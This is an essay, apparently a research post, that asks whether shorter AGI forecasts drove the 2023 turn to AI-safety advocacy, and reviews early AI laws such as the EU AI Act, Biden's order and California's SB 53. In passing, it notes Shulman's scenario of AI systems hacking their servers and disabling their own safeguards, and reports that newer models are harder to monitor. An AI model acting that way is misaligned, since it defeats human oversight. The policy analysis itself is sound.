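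Automatic rules would remove much of the need to agree on a year. But regulators would still need staff and reliable tests before the first threshold was reached, so the researchers urged governments to build these capacities immediately. The claim about costs is plausible for extra staff and better tests but harder to accept in general, because the paper gave no estimate and the cost of premature action depends on the policy.

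*Taking control* (2023), another policy paper from October, made the strongest use of a date. It warned that extinction risks "could occur very soon", citing Bengio's testimony that loss of control might emerge in as little as a few years. It argued that world leaders had a "fleeting window of opportunity" because AI was already powerful enough to alarm people but not yet to destroy them, and only a few companies could build the most advanced systems. It proposed moving that work to a secure international facility. Its date came from Bengio, who had given a wide range, and the paper cited only the early end.

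### LeCun's reply

LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, signed neither open letter. In June 2023 he told the BBC that AI would surpass human intelligence, but that researchers still lacked essential ideas and would need years, if not decades. He thought it was too early to ask how to make such a system safe, as it would have been to ask in 1930 how to make a turbojet safe. In October he told the Financial Times that the debate about existential risk was premature until someone had a design for a system that could learn as well as a cat.

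LeCun's estimate was similar to Bengio's, which may be why Bengio told the Senate that they agreed. Both thought that AI still lacked important aspects of reasoning, but they disagreed about what people could usefully do before anyone found the missing ideas. LeCun expected engineers to make the technology safe as they developed it, while Bengio feared that they would develop it before regulators were ready.

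LeCun's argument resembles Ord's point about nearsightedness, and it is a good objection to writing detailed technical standards for a machine nobody knows how to build. It is much weaker against incident reports or safety tests for new models, which regulators can start using on existing systems. It also does not apply to Amodei's forecast about biological weapons, which depended only on better versions of the chatbots already in use.

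Other critics objected to the dates. *Superintelligence*, in the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, accused OpenAI of overconfidence and warned Altman against trying to fulfil his own prophecy too early. Its headline said OpenAI was giving people ten years to prepare, although the company had only called its ten-year scenario conceivable. InformationWeek's *Tech Leaders Endorse AI 'Extinction' Bombshell Statement* reported that some people responded to the one-sentence statement by warning against alarmism.

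### How many texts argued from a date

Five of the nine texts use a date to support their argument. Only three of those dates are for AI that matches or surpasses people across a wide range of work. The count excludes Hinton's interview and tweet because he was describing his change of mind rather than proposing a policy.

| Text | Date given | Main grounds for urgency |
|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute, March | None | Existing systems and competition |
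| OpenAI, May | Conceivably within ten years, for AI above expert level in most fields | The date |
| Center for AI Safety, May | None | Expert authority |
| Anderljung and colleagues, July | None | Unpredictable abilities in the next models |
| Bengio, July | A few years to a couple of decades, for human-level AI | The date and the slowness of regulators |
| Amodei, July | Two to three years, for large-scale misuse | The date |
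| Russell, July | None | The unsolved problem of control |
| Bengio and colleagues, October | This decade or the next, for AI that outperforms people in many critical areas | The date and competition |
| *Taking control*, October | As little as a few years, for loss of control | The date and a closing window |

None of the five attached a probability to its date. OpenAI called its scenario "conceivable", Bengio called his range "plausible", and Amodei wrote of a "substantial risk". A legislator could not use these words to estimate the risk in a given year, or how much risk a year's delay would add. Amodei came closest to a full comparison, giving two to three years for the danger and five to seven for the chip factories, but those factories were meant to secure America's supply of chips and would not by themselves have stopped anyone from misusing AI.

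## Whether the forecasts caused the turn to advocacy

The public texts of 2023 can't show whether the turn to advocacy would have happened when it did without shorter timelines, because campaigners can cite a forecast that had little to do with their decision to campaign. If shorter timelines did trigger the turn, advocacy should have increased soon after forecasts moved earlier, and people whose forecasts had not changed should mostly not have joined.

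### The order of events

In August 2022, Cotra revised her forecast in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* and remarked that very short timelines had become much more common on LessWrong and in parts of the machine-learning field. Karnofsky (2023) announced on 23 February, in *Taking a leave of absence from Open Philanthropy*, that he would step away from the foundation for about three months to work on AI safety. He planned to start with the kind of safety standards he had recommended in January.

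| Date | AI results | Forecasts | Advocacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | AlphaZero | Median of 2034 among eight people at the Future of Humanity Institute | – |
| May–August 2020 | GPT-3 | Metaculus date for weak AGI falls to 2032 | – |
| July–October 2021 | – | Metaculus date returns to 2047 | Muehlhauser and Karnofsky advise patience |
| March–April 2022 | Chinchilla, PaLM | Metaculus date falls to 2036 | LessWrong alarm, soon retracted |
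| August 2022 | – | Cotra moves her median to 2040 | – |
| October–November 2022 | ChatGPT | Metaculus date falls to 2028 | Akash, Larsen and Jimenez propose buying time |
| December 2022–February 2023 | – | – | Grace's essay on slowing AI; Karnofsky turns to safety standards |
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | Metaculus date falls to 2026 | Pause letter |
| April–May 2023 | – | Hinton now expects AI smarter than people in 5 to 20 years | Muehlhauser's 12 policies; one-sentence statement on extinction |
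| July 2023 | – | Bengio tells the Senate a few years to a couple of decades | Senate testimony |
| October 2023 | – | AI researchers' date moves from 2060 to 2047 | *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress* |

The pause letter of 22 March 2023 is a reasonable starting point for the public campaign. It came 34 months after GPT-3, just over 11 months after Leong reported the April 2022 drop on Metaculus, and about seven months after Cotra's revision, but only 16 weeks after ChatGPT and eight days after GPT-4. Eight days is very little time to plan and write such a letter, so the Future of Life Institute may well have started work on it before GPT-4 came out.

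ChatGPT fits this order of events better than the 2022 forecasts do. The 11-month delay doesn't rule out the forecasts as a cause, because people need time to change their plans and agree on a demand. But forecasts and advocacy can also move together because both respond to the same AI results. The LessWrong writer who raised the alarm retracted it two days before Leong reported the new Metaculus date, and was probably reacting directly to PaLM and the other results.

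For most AI researchers, forecast dates moved earlier only in the survey that followed both open letters, so the campaign may have helped to shorten their timelines.

### Early dates without a campaign

In August 2020 the Metaculus crowd expected weak AGI in 12 years, and after the well-known drop of April 2022 it expected it in 14. The 2020 forecast was therefore nearer, both in years away and in calendar date, but no advocacy campaign followed it, and a year later the field's most influential funders were still advising patience.

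This counts against the idea that the forecasts simply triggered the advocacy, but does not refute it. The forecast date soon moved back again, so few people may have believed it. Perhaps a forecast has to be very near, and stay there, before people act on it. By the end of October 2022 the date was only about six years away. But ChatGPT came out a month later, so we cannot use the order of events to separate the effect of a very near date from that of ChatGPT.

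A group at the Future of Humanity Institute had short timelines even earlier. Ord described the evidence in a December 2025 reply to Yudkowsky's *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* (2025). In 2017 he had asked well-known members of the institute's staff, though not its director Nick Bostrom, to draw curves showing their probability of AGI by each year, without seeing one another's. The eight medians were 2024, 2032, 2034, 2034, 2034, 2035, 2054 and 2079, with a middle value of 2034, 17 years away. In 2022 Cotra's revised median for transformative AI was 18 years away.

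The philosopher William MacAskill, also replying to Yudkowsky, called this period the "Great AI Timelines Scare of 2017". As he remembered it, a couple of leading safety researchers had begun arguing for five-year timelines, and DeepMind's game-playing systems AlphaGo and AlphaZero had frightened people. Many others, including close advisers to people at Open Philanthropy, expected AGI in 10 to 20 years.

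The scare did not produce a public campaign. Three years later Dafoe, who worked at the same institute, still thought any blueprint for controlling AI would almost certainly fail. The group had only eight people, and Ord did not say which of them worked on policy. But some of the people best placed to start a campaign had timelines about as short as Cotra's later ones, and they kept doing research.

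### People who gave the date as a reason

Some people cited shorter timelines when they explained a change of course. The first reason Karnofsky gave was that he was very concerned transformative AI might arrive within the decade, though he thought this less than 50% likely. The second was that he preferred helping to build several organisations to running one indefinitely. When a reader asked whether his timelines had shortened, he answered that the move was partly about timelines, partly about the opportunities he saw, and partly about the foundation's stage of development.

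The date also looks less decisive given the history of his decision. The foundation's leaders had been discussing since 2018 how it could run without him, and had been preparing this step for more than a year, so the preparations must have begun before PaLM, the April drop on Metaculus and ChatGPT. The forecasts could have affected what he chose to do next more than whether he left.

Dustin Moskovitz, the foundation's main funder, commented under the same announcement that the foundation was spending too little on existential risks. One reason was that the FTX Future Fund, another large source of grants, had disappeared when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed. The other was that his AI timelines had become shorter over the previous five years or so. He expected spending on these risks to rise. His comment is good evidence that timelines influenced a major funder, but his views had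 changed gradually since about 2018, and more money for reducing existential risk would not necessarily mean more for advocacy.

Cirstea, an outsider commenting on a discussion of whether to spend funds over 20 or 50 years, knew of no Open Philanthropy spending plans revised for shorter timelines and suggested planning for five to ten years as well. *Our Progress in 2023 and Plans for 2024* (Berger, 2024) reported that the foundation's annual giving across all causes had nearly doubled in two years, to more than $750 million. The version of the review on the Effective Altruism Forum (Open Philanthropy, 2024) linked the foundation's expanded work on catastrophic risks to a "chaotic macro environment", which could refer to changes in AI, in the supply of money, or both.

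Shorter timelines also affected less prominent people, but seldom turned them into campaigners. When someone asked on the Effective Altruism Forum, *How have shorter AI timelines been affecting you*, most of the answers were about private life. One person had stopped paying into a pension, another had put off having a second child after their timelines shortened sharply in 2020, and several described anxiety or depression. In one unusual answer, a forecast had clearly changed someone's views on policy. This respondent, whose expected wait for AGI had fallen by more than half, had given money to AI work for the first time and become much more interested in governance and slowing AI down, but wasn't planning to change career.

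### What the other explanations predict

Other causes could have produced the same turn to advocacy, and they predict different patterns.

| Explanation | Predicted pattern |
|---|---|
| Shorter forecasts | Advocacy grows soon after dates move earlier, mainly among people who revised theirs |
| Public attention after ChatGPT and GPT-4 | Appeals to the public and governments multiply from early 2023, including from people whose dates had not changed |
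| Concrete proposals | Campaigns begin once researchers have policies to recommend |
| Well-known scientists speaking out | Campaigns begin after Hinton and Bengio give their warnings |
| Loss of hope in technical solutions | Alignment researchers turn to policy when their research fails, even if their dates stay the same |

Public attention is the explanation that best fits when the public campaign began. It does not explain the LessWrong alarm or the proposal to buy time, which both came before ChatGPT. But those texts were written mainly for AI researchers and companies, and the best-known appeals to governments came after ChatGPT was released. ChatGPT may therefore have changed whom people tried to persuade more than whether they wanted AI to slow down.

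Concrete proposals came too late to have started the campaign. In the autumn of 2022 the field still had few agreed goals, and Muehlhauser published his 12 policies the month after the pause letter. He wrote them partly because people had been asking him for ideas, which suggests that attention led to the proposals. The proposals probably helped the campaign continue. In May 2023 Open Philanthropy (2023) told its newsletter readers about Muehlhauser's list and Karnofsky's work on standards, and by July senators had detailed plans to discuss.

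Hinton's interview appeared 40 days after the pause letter, so it cannot have started the campaign either, though it made the later statement on extinction much more credible. The explanations overlap here, because Hinton and Bengio had both shortened their timelines before they spoke out. Shorter forecasts may therefore have mattered most by changing the minds of a few people whom governments were likely to listen to, but this seems to have happened long after the Metaculus drop of April 2022.

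### MIRI changes course

Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a useful case because its staff had for years expected AGI soon. In January 2024, its chief executive explained in *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* (Bourgon, 2024) that the institute had changed its strategy during 2023. It now put policy and communications ahead of research, and wanted the major governments to agree to halt progress towards AI smarter than humans.

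Bourgon's two main reasons were that MIRI had less hope that anyone would find technical solutions in time and that it had been surprised by how well the public and policymakers responded. Yudkowsky's TIME article calling for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large training runs was the magazine's most visited page for a week. At a Senate forum, Majority Leader Chuck Schumer asked attendees for their probability of doom while senators and staff took notes. Bourgon wrote that MIRI would not have predicted this interest at the start of the year.

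New AI systems played a smaller part. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were more impressive than some of the staff had expected, and made it seem more plausible that developers could build dangerous AGI with few further advances. But Bourgon wrote that "we already had short timelines". In an autumn 2023 poll of most of its researchers, the median estimate of the time until AGI was nine years and the mean was 14.6, with one outlier at 52. There is no earlier poll to compare these estimates with, so we can't tell how much they had changed.

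The dates suggest that the public response was the deciding factor in MIRI's turn to advocacy. MIRI had concluded by December 2020 that the research push it began in 2017 had "largely failed", but it spent the next two years looking for better plans, supporting smaller research projects and talking to other researchers. Forecast timelines were short and the research was failing throughout this period, yet MIRI made policy its priority only when people outside the field began to listen. The first successes of its own outreach then encouraged it to do more.

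However, the loss of hope is partly related to the forecast. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) gave growing pessimism about solving alignment "in time" as one of the reasons for the change, and whether a solution comes in time depends on when AGI arrives. That December, MIRI (2024) wrote that it considered an extinction-level catastrophe extremely likely unless governments suspended frontier research, a view that gives anyone who holds it reason to campaign under almost any timeline.

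Yudkowsky's public statements also suggest that shorter timelines did not cause his turn to advocacy. In 2017 he bet at even odds, not very seriously, that AI would kill everyone by 2030. In December 2022 he guessed on Twitter that scaling up ChatGPT would not be enough to reach AGI, and that getting there would take "surprisingly long from here". He published the TIME article three months later.

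### Did long timelines hold Open Philanthropy back?

Forecasts of distant AGI may have kept people out of advocacy, if forecasts influenced that choice at all. On 20 December 2025, Yudkowsky argued that Open Philanthropy and Oxford's effective altruists had been badly wrong to believe that AGI was probably 30 or more years away and that the chance of it ruining the world was below 10%. He thought these beliefs had controlled funding, and cited Cotra's report as the main example. He recalled Open Philanthropy staff telling him that they would base decisions about funding MIRI on roughly these views.

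Yudkowsky asked for evidence that people with more alarming views had controlled substantial money before ChatGPT. He would not count talks or internal debate. He later explained that he chose this cut-off because ChatGPT had changed which opinions drew contemptuous looks, so the foundation's later beliefs revealed little about how it had formed its earlier ones. He also thought that only ChatGPT had ended the deadlock. His charge therefore supports the idea that timelines affected funding, but he attributed the change to public attention.

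Ord's exercise is a strong answer to the claim about Oxford. The most informative replies about Open Philanthropy came on LessWrong, where Yudkowsky had also posted *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*. One researcher who had worked at a centre the foundation funded agreed that its views in 2020 amounted to roughly a 30-year median AGI timeline and a 10% chance of ruin. But the researcher doubted that this had changed technical grants much, because people usually prefer to work on scenarios in which AI comes soon, where they can have more influence. The researcher also could not recall many public communication projects in 2020 that were ready for funding.

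Karnofsky conceded that his old timelines might look bad, since he now put transformative AI at more than 50% likely by about 2031, but he did not accept that they had made him complacent. He wrote that a 10% to 50% chance by 2036 had felt high enough to justify urgent action, and that between 2016 and 2022 he had spent significant time asking what the foundation should do if it had only ten, five or three years. He also recalled that many of the people with the shortest timelines wanted more money for alignment research and less effort on policy. If he remembered correctly, adopting their timelines might have delayed the turn to advocacy.

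Both sides had some support. Alexander, on Astral Codex Ten, had expected Cotra's report to affect millions of dollars in funding. Yudkowsky added that an Open Philanthropy contest for critiques of its views had given all its prize money to entries arguing for longer timelines and lower risk. Another commenter suggested that reputation mattered more in MIRI's case, because the academics Open Philanthropy consulted had dismissed MIRI as cranks. That last account was a rumour, and Karnofsky was defending his own record.

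The published record supports Karnofsky on one point, that the foundation was not planning only for its median date. His 2016 essay gave the chance of transformative AI within 20 years as an important reason for making the subject such a high priority. The essay does not show what the foundation would have funded if its median had been 2035. The staff might have accepted more risk from an uncertain policy, or they might just have funded more alignment research.

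### What private records could settle

Much of the evidence is people's memory of what they believed years earlier. MacAskill remembered Ord's 2017 median as 15 years, but it was 17 on Ord's own curve. People also had reasons to keep their dates private. A participant in the LessWrong discussion described a confidential talk in 2018 by two people close to Open Philanthropy. The speakers took short timelines seriously but would not say so openly, because they feared drawing others into building AI without convincing them of the danger. Another commenter wished people would publish hashes of such beliefs. A hash is a short code computed from a document, which lets its author keep the document secret and later prove what it said.

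Davidson's report, which gave an earlier date than Cotra's, appeared about two months after ChatGPT. An engineer who had worked on it wrote that its basic model existed in a spreadsheet in December 2021, and that the report was nearly final well before ChatGPT came out. Open Philanthropy's staff were therefore developing an argument for shorter timelines before the public took an interest, though the spreadsheet is not enough to establish whether anyone made grants because of it.

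The foundation's grant files from the summer and autumn of 2022 would be more useful, because many forecasts had moved earlier by then and ChatGPT had not been released. If staff were approving advocacy projects that they would have rejected in 2021, and gave shorter AGI timelines as the reason, the case that forecasts caused the turn to advocacy would be much stronger. ChatGPT would be the better explanation if they rejected such projects until early 2023 and then accepted them without changing their forecasts. Early drafts of the pause letter could also show when the Future of Life Institute decided to write it, and whether its staff were discussing a forecast or the chatbot.

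## Whether a nearer date justified acting at once

A shorter timeline could be a good reason to turn to advocacy even if it was not what moved most people to do so. The campaigners of 2022 and 2023 rarely set out every step from "AI may come soon" to "governments must act now". In its strongest form, the argument has four premises:

1. There is a substantial chance that AI able to cause a catastrophe will arrive within about ten years.
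2. Governments need years to put useful policies in place.
3. People already know enough about some helpful policies to ask for them.
4. Waiting to learn more would lose more, on average, than acting early and getting some things wrong.

Anyone who accepts all four premises should press for those policies at once. The argument requires only that dangerous AI within ten years be likely enough to matter, even if it is unlikely. Shorter forecasts directly support only the first premise. They can't show which policies would help, and under the waiting rule a nearer date can increase both what is gained and what is lost by waiting.

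### Are the forecasts good enough to use?

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argued that governments should not base costly policies on estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction. Forecasters can defend a probability by pointing to similar past events, as car insurers do with accidents, by reasoning from a reliable theory, or by showing that their earlier forecasts were accurate. Astronomers can estimate the risk from large asteroids because they have observed thousands of small impacts and understand the physics. Narayanan and Kapoor thought nothing in the past resembled extinction from AI closely enough to support an estimate. They also found the assumptions behind forecasts based on the brain's computation, such as Cotra's, far weaker than those behind asteroid models.

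A forecaster's accurate record doesn't show that their estimates of very rare risks are reliable. Suppose two forecasters know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a figure below 1%. That forecaster greatly exaggerates very rare risks, but Narayanan and Kapoor calculated that detecting the difference would take about a hundred million forecasts with one standard scoring rule and about a trillion with another. In the 2022 tournament of superforecasters and experts, a quarter of the AI experts put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters put it at almost zero. A government that restricts people's freedom owes them an explanation, and Narayanan and Kapoor did not think a guess was sufficient.

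Most of this criticism concerns how likely AI is to kill everyone, not when powerful AI will arrive. Narayanan and Kapoor were more favourable to forecasts of AI milestones, because forecasters can build up a track record on them, but they thought the milestones often meant too little. Metaculus users, for example, gave a 96% chance that machines would reach "parity" with human intelligence before 2040. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the figure but did not think governments could learn much from it, because the question required only good results on graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science.

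One reader replied that if nobody can estimate the risk, Narayanan and Kapoor could not be confident that restricting AI development was unnecessary, let alone that it would probably increase the risk, as they also claimed. They wanted governments to choose policies that would do good even if the risk was negligible, and the reader asked whether the policies shouldn't also do good if the risk was high. Narayanan and Kapoor held that the burden of proof falls on whoever wants to restrict freedom, which is a reasonable principle for a democracy but doesn't make the danger any less likely.

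Their criticism does little to weaken the first premise, because a government that can't tell a 5% chance from a 30% chance still has no grounds for treating it as zero. When forecasters have been wrong since 2023, they have also mostly expected progress too late. The criticism is a stronger objection to the claim that delay does more harm than error, because someone who can't tell whether a year's delay adds one percentage point of risk or four can't use the forecast to choose between a rough law now and a better one next year.

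### How long the first rules took

Four attempts to regulate advanced AI, two of them in California, show how long governments need and how well early rules last.

| Rule | Start | Adoption | Effect | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Proposal in April 2021 | Published July 2024 | In stages from February 2025 to August 2028 | In force, with some rules postponed |
| US executive order on AI | Drafting in 2023 | Signed 30 October 2023 | Reporting duty from early 2024 | Revoked 20 January 2025 |
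| California's SB 1047 | Introduced February 2024 | Passed August 2024 | None | Vetoed 29 September 2024 |
| California's SB 53 | Introduced January 2025 | Signed 29 September 2025 | From 1 January 2026 | In force |

The European Commission proposed the AI Act more than a year and a half before ChatGPT came out. The proposal sorted uses of AI by risk and set the strictest conditions for "high-risk" uses, such as hiring. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service keeps up to date, the Parliament and the national governments later added a chapter on general-purpose models such as OpenAI's GPTs. That chapter has applied since 2 August 2025, and enforcement began a year later. The EU took more than five years to go from the first proposal to rules it could enforce against developers of these models.

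The rules for high-risk systems are taking even longer. Companies can show that they comply by following official technical standards, which the Commission requested from Europe's standards bodies in May 2023. The bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one of the standards. Partly because of this delay, the EU amended the Act in 2026 and postponed the high-risk rules. Some will now apply from December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products from August 2028, more than seven years after the proposal. Raposo (2026), who thinks the Act regulates too much, complained in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the amendment was mostly cosmetic and only gave the EU more time.

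The oldest part of the EU's AI Act will take effect last. Negotiators settled the chapter on general-purpose models in December 2023, and it applied 20 months later. They could move that fast because they were adding it to an existing bill. Starting early helped the EU respond to ChatGPT, but it needed the rules for general-purpose models before the detailed rules it had already drafted.

The Act has since become useful in circumstances its drafters did not have in mind in 2021. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reported in November that the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information on recent safety incidents, including how many there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed in response. It also asked about reports that newer models were harder to monitor. Campaigners and researchers urged EU leaders to go further if necessary,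 up to fining companies and removing models from the market. They pointed out that the most demanding duties rested on companies' own declarations, and that the EU needed the capacity to check them.

President Biden's executive order came much more quickly, a little over seven months after the pause letter. It required developers of the largest models to tell the government about their training runs and safety test results, and in September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule to make this reporting regular. Winter and Bullock (2026) estimated in *Radical Optionality* that the rule would have required about five companies to send one email each every few months. OpenAI and Anthropic suggested changes, but the companies concerned did not object to the basic idea. Some conservatives objected to the rule's legal basis, the Defense Production Act, which gives the president special powers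 over industry.

President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, less than 15 months after Biden had signed it, and the government later abandoned the reporting rule. The AI Safety Institute, which the Commerce Department set up after the order, still tests models as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. According to Winter and Bullock, its British counterpart has about ten times as much funding. The order shows that a government can act within months if it doesn't need a legislature, but the next president can also undo such an action without one.

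In California, SB 1047 would have required developers of very expensive models to take precautions against catastrophic harm, including keeping the ability to shut a model down. The legislature passed it within seven months, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Exactly a year later he signed SB 53, a lighter bill by the same state senator, Scott Wiener. SB 53 dropped the shutdown requirement but kept the duties to publish safety plans and protect whistleblowers. Large developers must publish how they manage catastrophic risks and report serious incidents to the state. Winter and Bullock pointed out that the whistleblower protections cover only employees whose job is to deal with catastrophic risks.

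California took just under 23 months to go from its first bill to a law in effect, and New York has since passed a similar law, the RAISE Act. Both could still be short-lived. In June 2025 Congress considered a bill with a provision that would have stopped states from enforcing almost any AI law for ten years, but the Senate removed the provision by 99 votes to 1.

Comprehensive laws seem to take years, while executive orders and disclosure laws can take much less time. The difference matters for someone deciding in spring 2023 what to campaign for. Interpolating between the dates in Cotra's 2022 forecast gives about a 7.5% chance that transformative AI would arrive before January 2026, when SB 53 took effect. The chance rises to about 17% by the middle of 2030, when a campaign begun that spring would have finished if it took as long as Europe's slowest rules.

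### How well the compute thresholds aged

All these rules used training compute to decide which models to cover. The executive order and both California bills set the threshold at 10^26 FLOP. SB 1047 covered only models that also cost more than $100 million to train, and SB 53's heaviest duties apply only to companies with annual revenue above $500 million. The EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP.

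Winter and Bullock thought a law that relied only on a fixed compute threshold would go out of date fairly quickly. In January 2025, a few months after the veto of SB 1047, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, one of the best reasoning models of its time. DeepSeek had apparently spent less than $6 million on the final training run of R1's base model. Winter and Bullock concluded that this would have made the bill's $100 million threshold more or less obsolete, and that changing the figure would have required a new bill.

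DeepSeek's model was also below the compute thresholds. It used 37 billion parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. By the formula C ≈ 6ND, that is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the EU's threshold and a thirtieth of the American one. Better algorithms also keep reducing the compute needed to reach a given capability. If they make training about three times as efficient each year, as Epoch's data suggest, then by late 2026 a developer could use about a thirtieth of the compute to match what 10^26 FLOP could achieve when Biden signed his order.

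It is still too strong to call the thresholds obsolete. They would have continued to cover the biggest models from the richest developers, which are usually the first to reach a new level of ability, but would have missed the cheaper models that catch up some months later. That gap is serious in a law against misuse, since criminals can use the cheaper models, but less serious in a law meant to give early warning of what AI can do.

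Winter and Bullock recommended letting an agency define which models a law covers, because an agency can update a definition faster than a legislature can. Early versions of SB 1047 came closer to this. Winter and Bullock thought the sponsors had probably added the fixed threshold based on cost to reassure start-ups that the bill would never apply to them. The EU gave its AI Office considerable freedom to decide which models pose systemic risk, but the Act itself requires the rules to apply to individual models rather than to the companies that make them. Developers are often unsure whether changing an existing model creates a new one, with a full set of obligations.

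### Which policies were ready

The same records help test the claim that people already knew what to ask for. Rules on reporting, publication of safety plans and government testing were ready in 2023, in that officials could write them, companies could follow them, and few people thought they would do much harm. Detailed technical standards were not ready, since Europe's standards bodies finished only one in more than three years. Nobody has tried licences for frontier models, so whether they were ready is still a matter of opinion.

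Winter and Bullock gave an older example of a law that came too early, the Audio Home Recording Act, which Congress passed in 1992 to regulate home copying of music. Personal computers made it mostly obsolete almost at once. Winter and Bullock thought governments had generally been terrible at predicting how a technology would develop, and that laws against poorly understood risks often failed or backfired.

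Even for the lighter measures, it is easier to show that they were practical than that they were useful. SB 53 and the European rules now produce information about the most advanced models, but it is too early to tell whether officials will use that information to prevent a disaster. The third premise is therefore fairly well supported for policies that help a government learn, but much less so for policies that restrict what developers may build.

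### Is influence worth more later?

A campaigner who expects dangerous AI soon might still achieve more by waiting until a policy would have the most effect. Carl Shulman, a researcher known for detailed scenarios of how superhuman AI might develop, did not sign the pause letter but supported the later statement on extinction. In a 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours, he said that any willingness to pause is "going to be much more impactful later on".

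Shulman expects progress to speed up enormously once AI can automate AI research. The worst dangers would appear at about the same time, such as AI systems hacking the servers they run on and disabling their own safeguards. Having six months for safety work at that stage instead of two could make a huge difference, and clear evidence of these abilities would make politicians more willing to act. An early voluntary pause might mean "giving up the opportunity to do pauses at that later stage". If only the companies most worried about extinction paused, the least worried ones would gain ground, and the careful companies would later have less time to work on safety before others caught up.

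*Pause For Thought*, an article on Astral Codex Ten, used the name "surgical pause" for a similar position, that developers should stop just before somebody builds dangerous AI.

The strength of this objection depends on whether an early pause makes a later one less likely. Some people in the field have guessed that a year of safety research with quite advanced AI is worth ten times as much as a year with the systems of the early 2020s. If they are right, and ignoring the other drawbacks of pausing, an early pause is a mistake if it lowers the chance of an equally long later one by more than ten percentage points. If an early pause makes a later one more likely, the two don't conflict.

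The leader of PauseAI US thinks an early campaign makes a later pause more likely. She argues that people need time to get used to the idea, and that a frightening incident will lead to a pause only if they have already heard of one. Others cite research showing that American presidents tend to gain influence over Congress when they win votes there, rather than use it up. But that research is about winning, and most early campaigns lose. California is a more encouraging example, because the defeat of SB 1047 did not prevent SB 53. The governor responded to the first bill by asking experts for advice, and their report helped to shape the second.

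A surgical pause also requires someone to recognise the right moment, which calls for a better forecast than an early pause does. The critical period could be short. If it lasts only a few months, a government that waits until then to start writing a law will be too late. Even Biden's order, which needed no vote in Congress, came seven months after the pause letter. Before the critical period began, officials would already need the legal authority, the staff and a way to measure what AI systems can do.

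Shulman largely agreed with this last point. He was enthusiastic about the reporting requirement in Biden's order because it would let the government see what was happening and intervene if there was evidence of more immediate danger. He also said he might feel differently about a pause if all the great powers had agreed to it in a binding treaty. He would put an early pause "quite far down the list" of requests to policymakers, below more work on alignment and enabling governments to limit reckless competition between companies. His objection to an early pause is a good reason to choose early policies carefully, but it doesn't justify putting off every request.

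Attention to AI risk grew after 2023, as one would expect from Shulman's argument. Uuk reported that by November 2026 European leaders were renewing their push for a global agreement on AI. Voters' concerns about AI and data centres had helped the Democrats win both chambers of Congress in the American midterm elections, and the leaders hoped this would make an agreement more likely. Someone who had saved all their effort for this moment would have found a more receptive audience, but would have had no European law under which to question the companies.

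### Can early rules do lasting damage?

A fairly short timeline doesn't commit anyone to supporting regulation. Dean Ball, who helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, thinks some form of superintelligence is very likely within 20 years. But he rejects the assumption behind acting at once, which is that mistakes do less harm than delay. In an interview with Wiblin, he argued that if governments imposed the wrong rules too early, they could freeze society into a brittle political and economic order.

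So far, governments have loosened or dropped early AI rules more easily than this fear would suggest. The EU amended the AI Act less than two years after publishing it, and California replaced a failed bill with a milder one. The US executive order lasted less than 15 months and was too fragile to do lasting good. But this is only a few years of evidence, and a federal law might be much harder to change. Winter and Bullock noted that Congress passed only 27 bills that became law in 2023, which makes any mistake it enacts hard to correct.

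### Can a date be too near for legislation?

Critics of the LessWrong alarm correctly pointed out in April 2022 that campaigning for a law that takes five years would be a waste of effort if AGI were certain to arrive within two, but almost nobody is that certain. Ord's *Broad Timelines*, an essay from March 2026, examines a forecast by Kokotajlo in which 2028 was the most likely year for AI to match top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Kokotajlo nevertheless gave only a 27% chance that it would do so by then. His median was 2030, and he gave a 10% chance that it would take until after 2050.

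Ord divided this forecast by American presidential terms. It implied a 28% chance that such AI would arrive during the current term, 35% during the next, 13% during the one after that, and 24% later. A law that took effect in January 2029 would therefore have a 72% chance of being in time, even on the forecast of someone who expects such AI unusually soon.

Ord used the same reasoning to decide whether to write another book, which would need about five years to have much influence. He put the chance that transformative AI would come first at about one in five, so the risk of being too late reduced the book's expected value by only about a fifth. He guessed that people whose best option takes five to ten years to produce results should still choose it about half the time. A similar reduction applies to a campaign for a slow law, which is still worth running if the law is more than slightly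 better than the quick alternatives.

Forethought questioned whether people can achieve more if AI comes soon. It roughly compared a world where AI fully automates AI research by the end of 2027 with one where this happens by 2035. The community of people who work on AI risk has grown 10% to 25% a year, and at those rates it would become two to six times as large in the eight extra years. Forethought also estimated that a future without an AI takeover would be 30% to 50% more valuable with the 2035 date, mainly because very fast progress makes it easier for a few people to seize power. Concentrating on 2027 would be justified only if someone could reduce the risk of a takeover by at least 1.3 to 1.5 times as much in that world as in the later one.

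Forethought believed that well-informed researchers and policymakers who could start work immediately might well meet this condition, but that donors probably would not, because a year or two before AI automates its own development there would be plenty of money and too few skilled people to use it. The right plan therefore differs between advocates. An experienced official with a bill already before a committee has good reason to act as if AGI will arrive soon. A student hoping to influence policy, or a donor supporting candidates for junior office, will probably do more good if AGI arrives later, and should plan for that.

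### What a missed date costs

Some people in the field worried in 2023 that their warnings had succeeded too soon, because they thought dangerous AI was probably more than ten years away. They feared that by 2028 the public might remember the alarm of 2023 as it remembered *The Limits to Growth*, a 1972 book that many people came to regard as a false prophecy of collapse. Politicians who had spoken out would then feel foolish and be harder to persuade just as the real danger was beginning.

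The best reply to the worry about crying wolf was that AI would keep improving visibly. If it was doing remarkable things in 2033, few people would call the warnings of 2023 false alarms. Sceptics answered that visible progress might make matters worse, because people who had used AI for ten years without a disaster could conclude that it was safe. Events have so far supported the reply. More than three years after the two open letters, AI systems have caused incidents serious enough for the European Commission to investigate, and governments are more concerned than they were.

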